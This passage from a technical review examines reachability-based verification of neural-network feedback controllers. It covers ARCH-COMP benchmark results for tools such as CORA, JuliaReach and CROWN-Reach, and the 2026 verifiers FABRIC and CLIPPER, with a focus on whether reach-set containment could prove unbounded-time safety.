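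With this method, the sequence of reach sets closes by design, but someone has to choose a set that a controller can make invariant. Earlier work had supplied two suitable regions for the double integrator. According to the paper, some sets cannot be made invariant, and it is unclear how to find a suitable one for learned or general nonlinear dynamics.

All these loops have fewer state variables than a quadrotor, which has 12. The ball has two, the cart-pole four and the cruise controller six. Julian and Kochenderfer's turning system has seven, but they held two constant.

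### What the yearly competition measures

The ARCH-COMP reports give the broadest picture of what current tools can do, and every requirement in them ends at a fixed time. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compare five tools on 12 problems. Three of the tools are CORA, JuliaReach and NNV. The others are CROWN-Reach, which builds on the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier, and immrax, which computes with intervals and polytopes. Six of the problems show the range:

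| Problem | State variables | Control steps | Tools that proved the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | All five |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Navigation | 4 | 30 | All five for one controller, two for the other |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | None |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | CORA, from a smaller initial set |

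Some of these problems could not be extended to unlimited time as stated. In the cruise-control problem, the front car brakes at about 2 metres per second squared throughout, so it would stop after roughly 16 seconds. In the model, it would then drive backwards. The unicycle has to reach a goal region within ten seconds, and in simulations it arrives only at the last moment. The requirement doesn't cover what it does next. In another problem, a cart on a spring has to reach a region 0.3 units wide at a speed of at least 0.6 units per second, so it must leave the region within half a second.

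The quadrotor and the cart-pole are better candidates for a containment test because their states must stay near a target. The cart-pole's position, angle and angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10, a period of 100 control steps. If the stepwise enclosure at one of these steps lay inside the enclosure at an earlier one, and every enclosure in between also met the requirement, the pole would stay balanced for as long as the model remains accurate.

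The results also suggest that the growth of the sets would be a greater obstacle to closing than computing time. CORA proved the quadrotor's requirement in 30 seconds, and at the same speed per step, even 467 steps would take only about five minutes. But CROWN-Reach had to cut the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only from an initial set 1% as wide in each of six coordinates.

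On the docking problem, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set "explodes over time". The safety requirement limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. It has no influence on how fast the computed set grows, so its nonlinearity, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues blame for the difficulty, can't be the whole explanation. JuliaReach did prove the requirement after halving the range of initial velocities, which suggests that splitting the initial set into smaller pieces would help, as it does in other loops where large sets grow and small ones shrink.

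The training method had a large effect on verification. The navigation problem has two controllers for the same robot, one trained in the standard way on single states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the first in 423 seconds and the second in 2 seconds, while JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the second. The competition did not test reach-set containment for either controller, but a controller that keeps enclosures small over 30 steps is a much better starting point for such a test.

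immrax solved a different problem from the other four tools, because it treats the network as acting continuously, whereas they hold each command until the next control instant. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation of a requirement that the other four had proved. Both results can be correct, since they concern different loops. For the same reason, a closed sequence for one loop would prove nothing about the other.

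The 2026 round kept the same 12 problems. Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools, since NNV did not take part. They note that JuliaReach had become considerably faster on some problems after its developers reworked its libraries. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues also presents reach sets as a way to check safety over a finite horizon, but the stepwise enclosures it describes would suit a containment test.

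### Two verifiers from 2026

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, from March 2026, uses a containment test to prove that trajectories reach a goal, rather than to prove unbounded-time safety. FABRIC divides a fixed horizon into two parts. For the unicycle, it computes enclosures forwards from the initial set for 47 steps, and works backwards from the goal to find a set of states that are certain to reach it in three steps. If the forward set at step 47 lies inside this backward set, every trajectory reaches the goal at step 50. The backward set is a box, so the comparison is easy.

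Because the outer set contains states that will reach the goal, this containment shows that the loop gets there, but not that it stays there or in any other region afterward. To show that the loop avoids unsafe states, FABRIC runs a second backward analysis from those states and checks that the forward set does not intersect the resulting set. For the smallest unicycle network, the two analyses together took 573 seconds, compared with 1,303 for a purely forward analysis. On the other two test systems, running both took longer than the forward analysis alone.

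If the goal contains no unsafe states, one more enclosure step, starting from the goal itself, could extend such a result to unlimited time by showing that the goal is invariant. The competition's unicycle goal fails this test with any controller because it is a box that includes nonzero speeds and therefore has the unsuitable corners described earlier.

CLIPPER, the verifier Akinwande and colleagues present in *Closing the Loop*, published in September 2026, also stops at a fixed horizon. It uses branch and bound. When its bounds are too loose to decide, it splits either the range of a neuron's input or the range of a state variable at some step, and bounds each part separately. Splitting states at intermediate steps as well as at the start made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of splits.

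CLIPPER is fast enough to make longer runs realistic. It certified all 50 steps of the discrete-time version of the competition's cruise-control problem in half a second, while OvertPoly, an earlier solver based on mixed-integer programming, took 12 seconds. Good results on one version of a problem do not always carry over to another. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the quadrotor's requirement in the competition, which uses a continuous-time plant, but neither did in the discrete-time comparison.

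Adding a containment test to CLIPPER would take little work. By default, it stores a box for each step and computes each box from the whole of the previous one, so the sequence is stepwise. Comparing boxes takes almost no time. If a box touches the unsafe set, CLIPPER can tighten it by bounding several steps together. The tightened box and those after it could still serve as outer sets, as long as CLIPPER recomputes the later boxes from the tightened one.

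It is less certain that a containment test would ever succeed with boxes. Akinwande and colleagues name them as CLIPPER's main limitation, partly because of the wrapping effect. They suspect this is why CORA, which uses zonotopes, was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems. The corners of a box are also as unsuitable here as they were for the unicycle's goal, so CLIPPER would probably need another shape to pass the test for most of the competition's vehicles.
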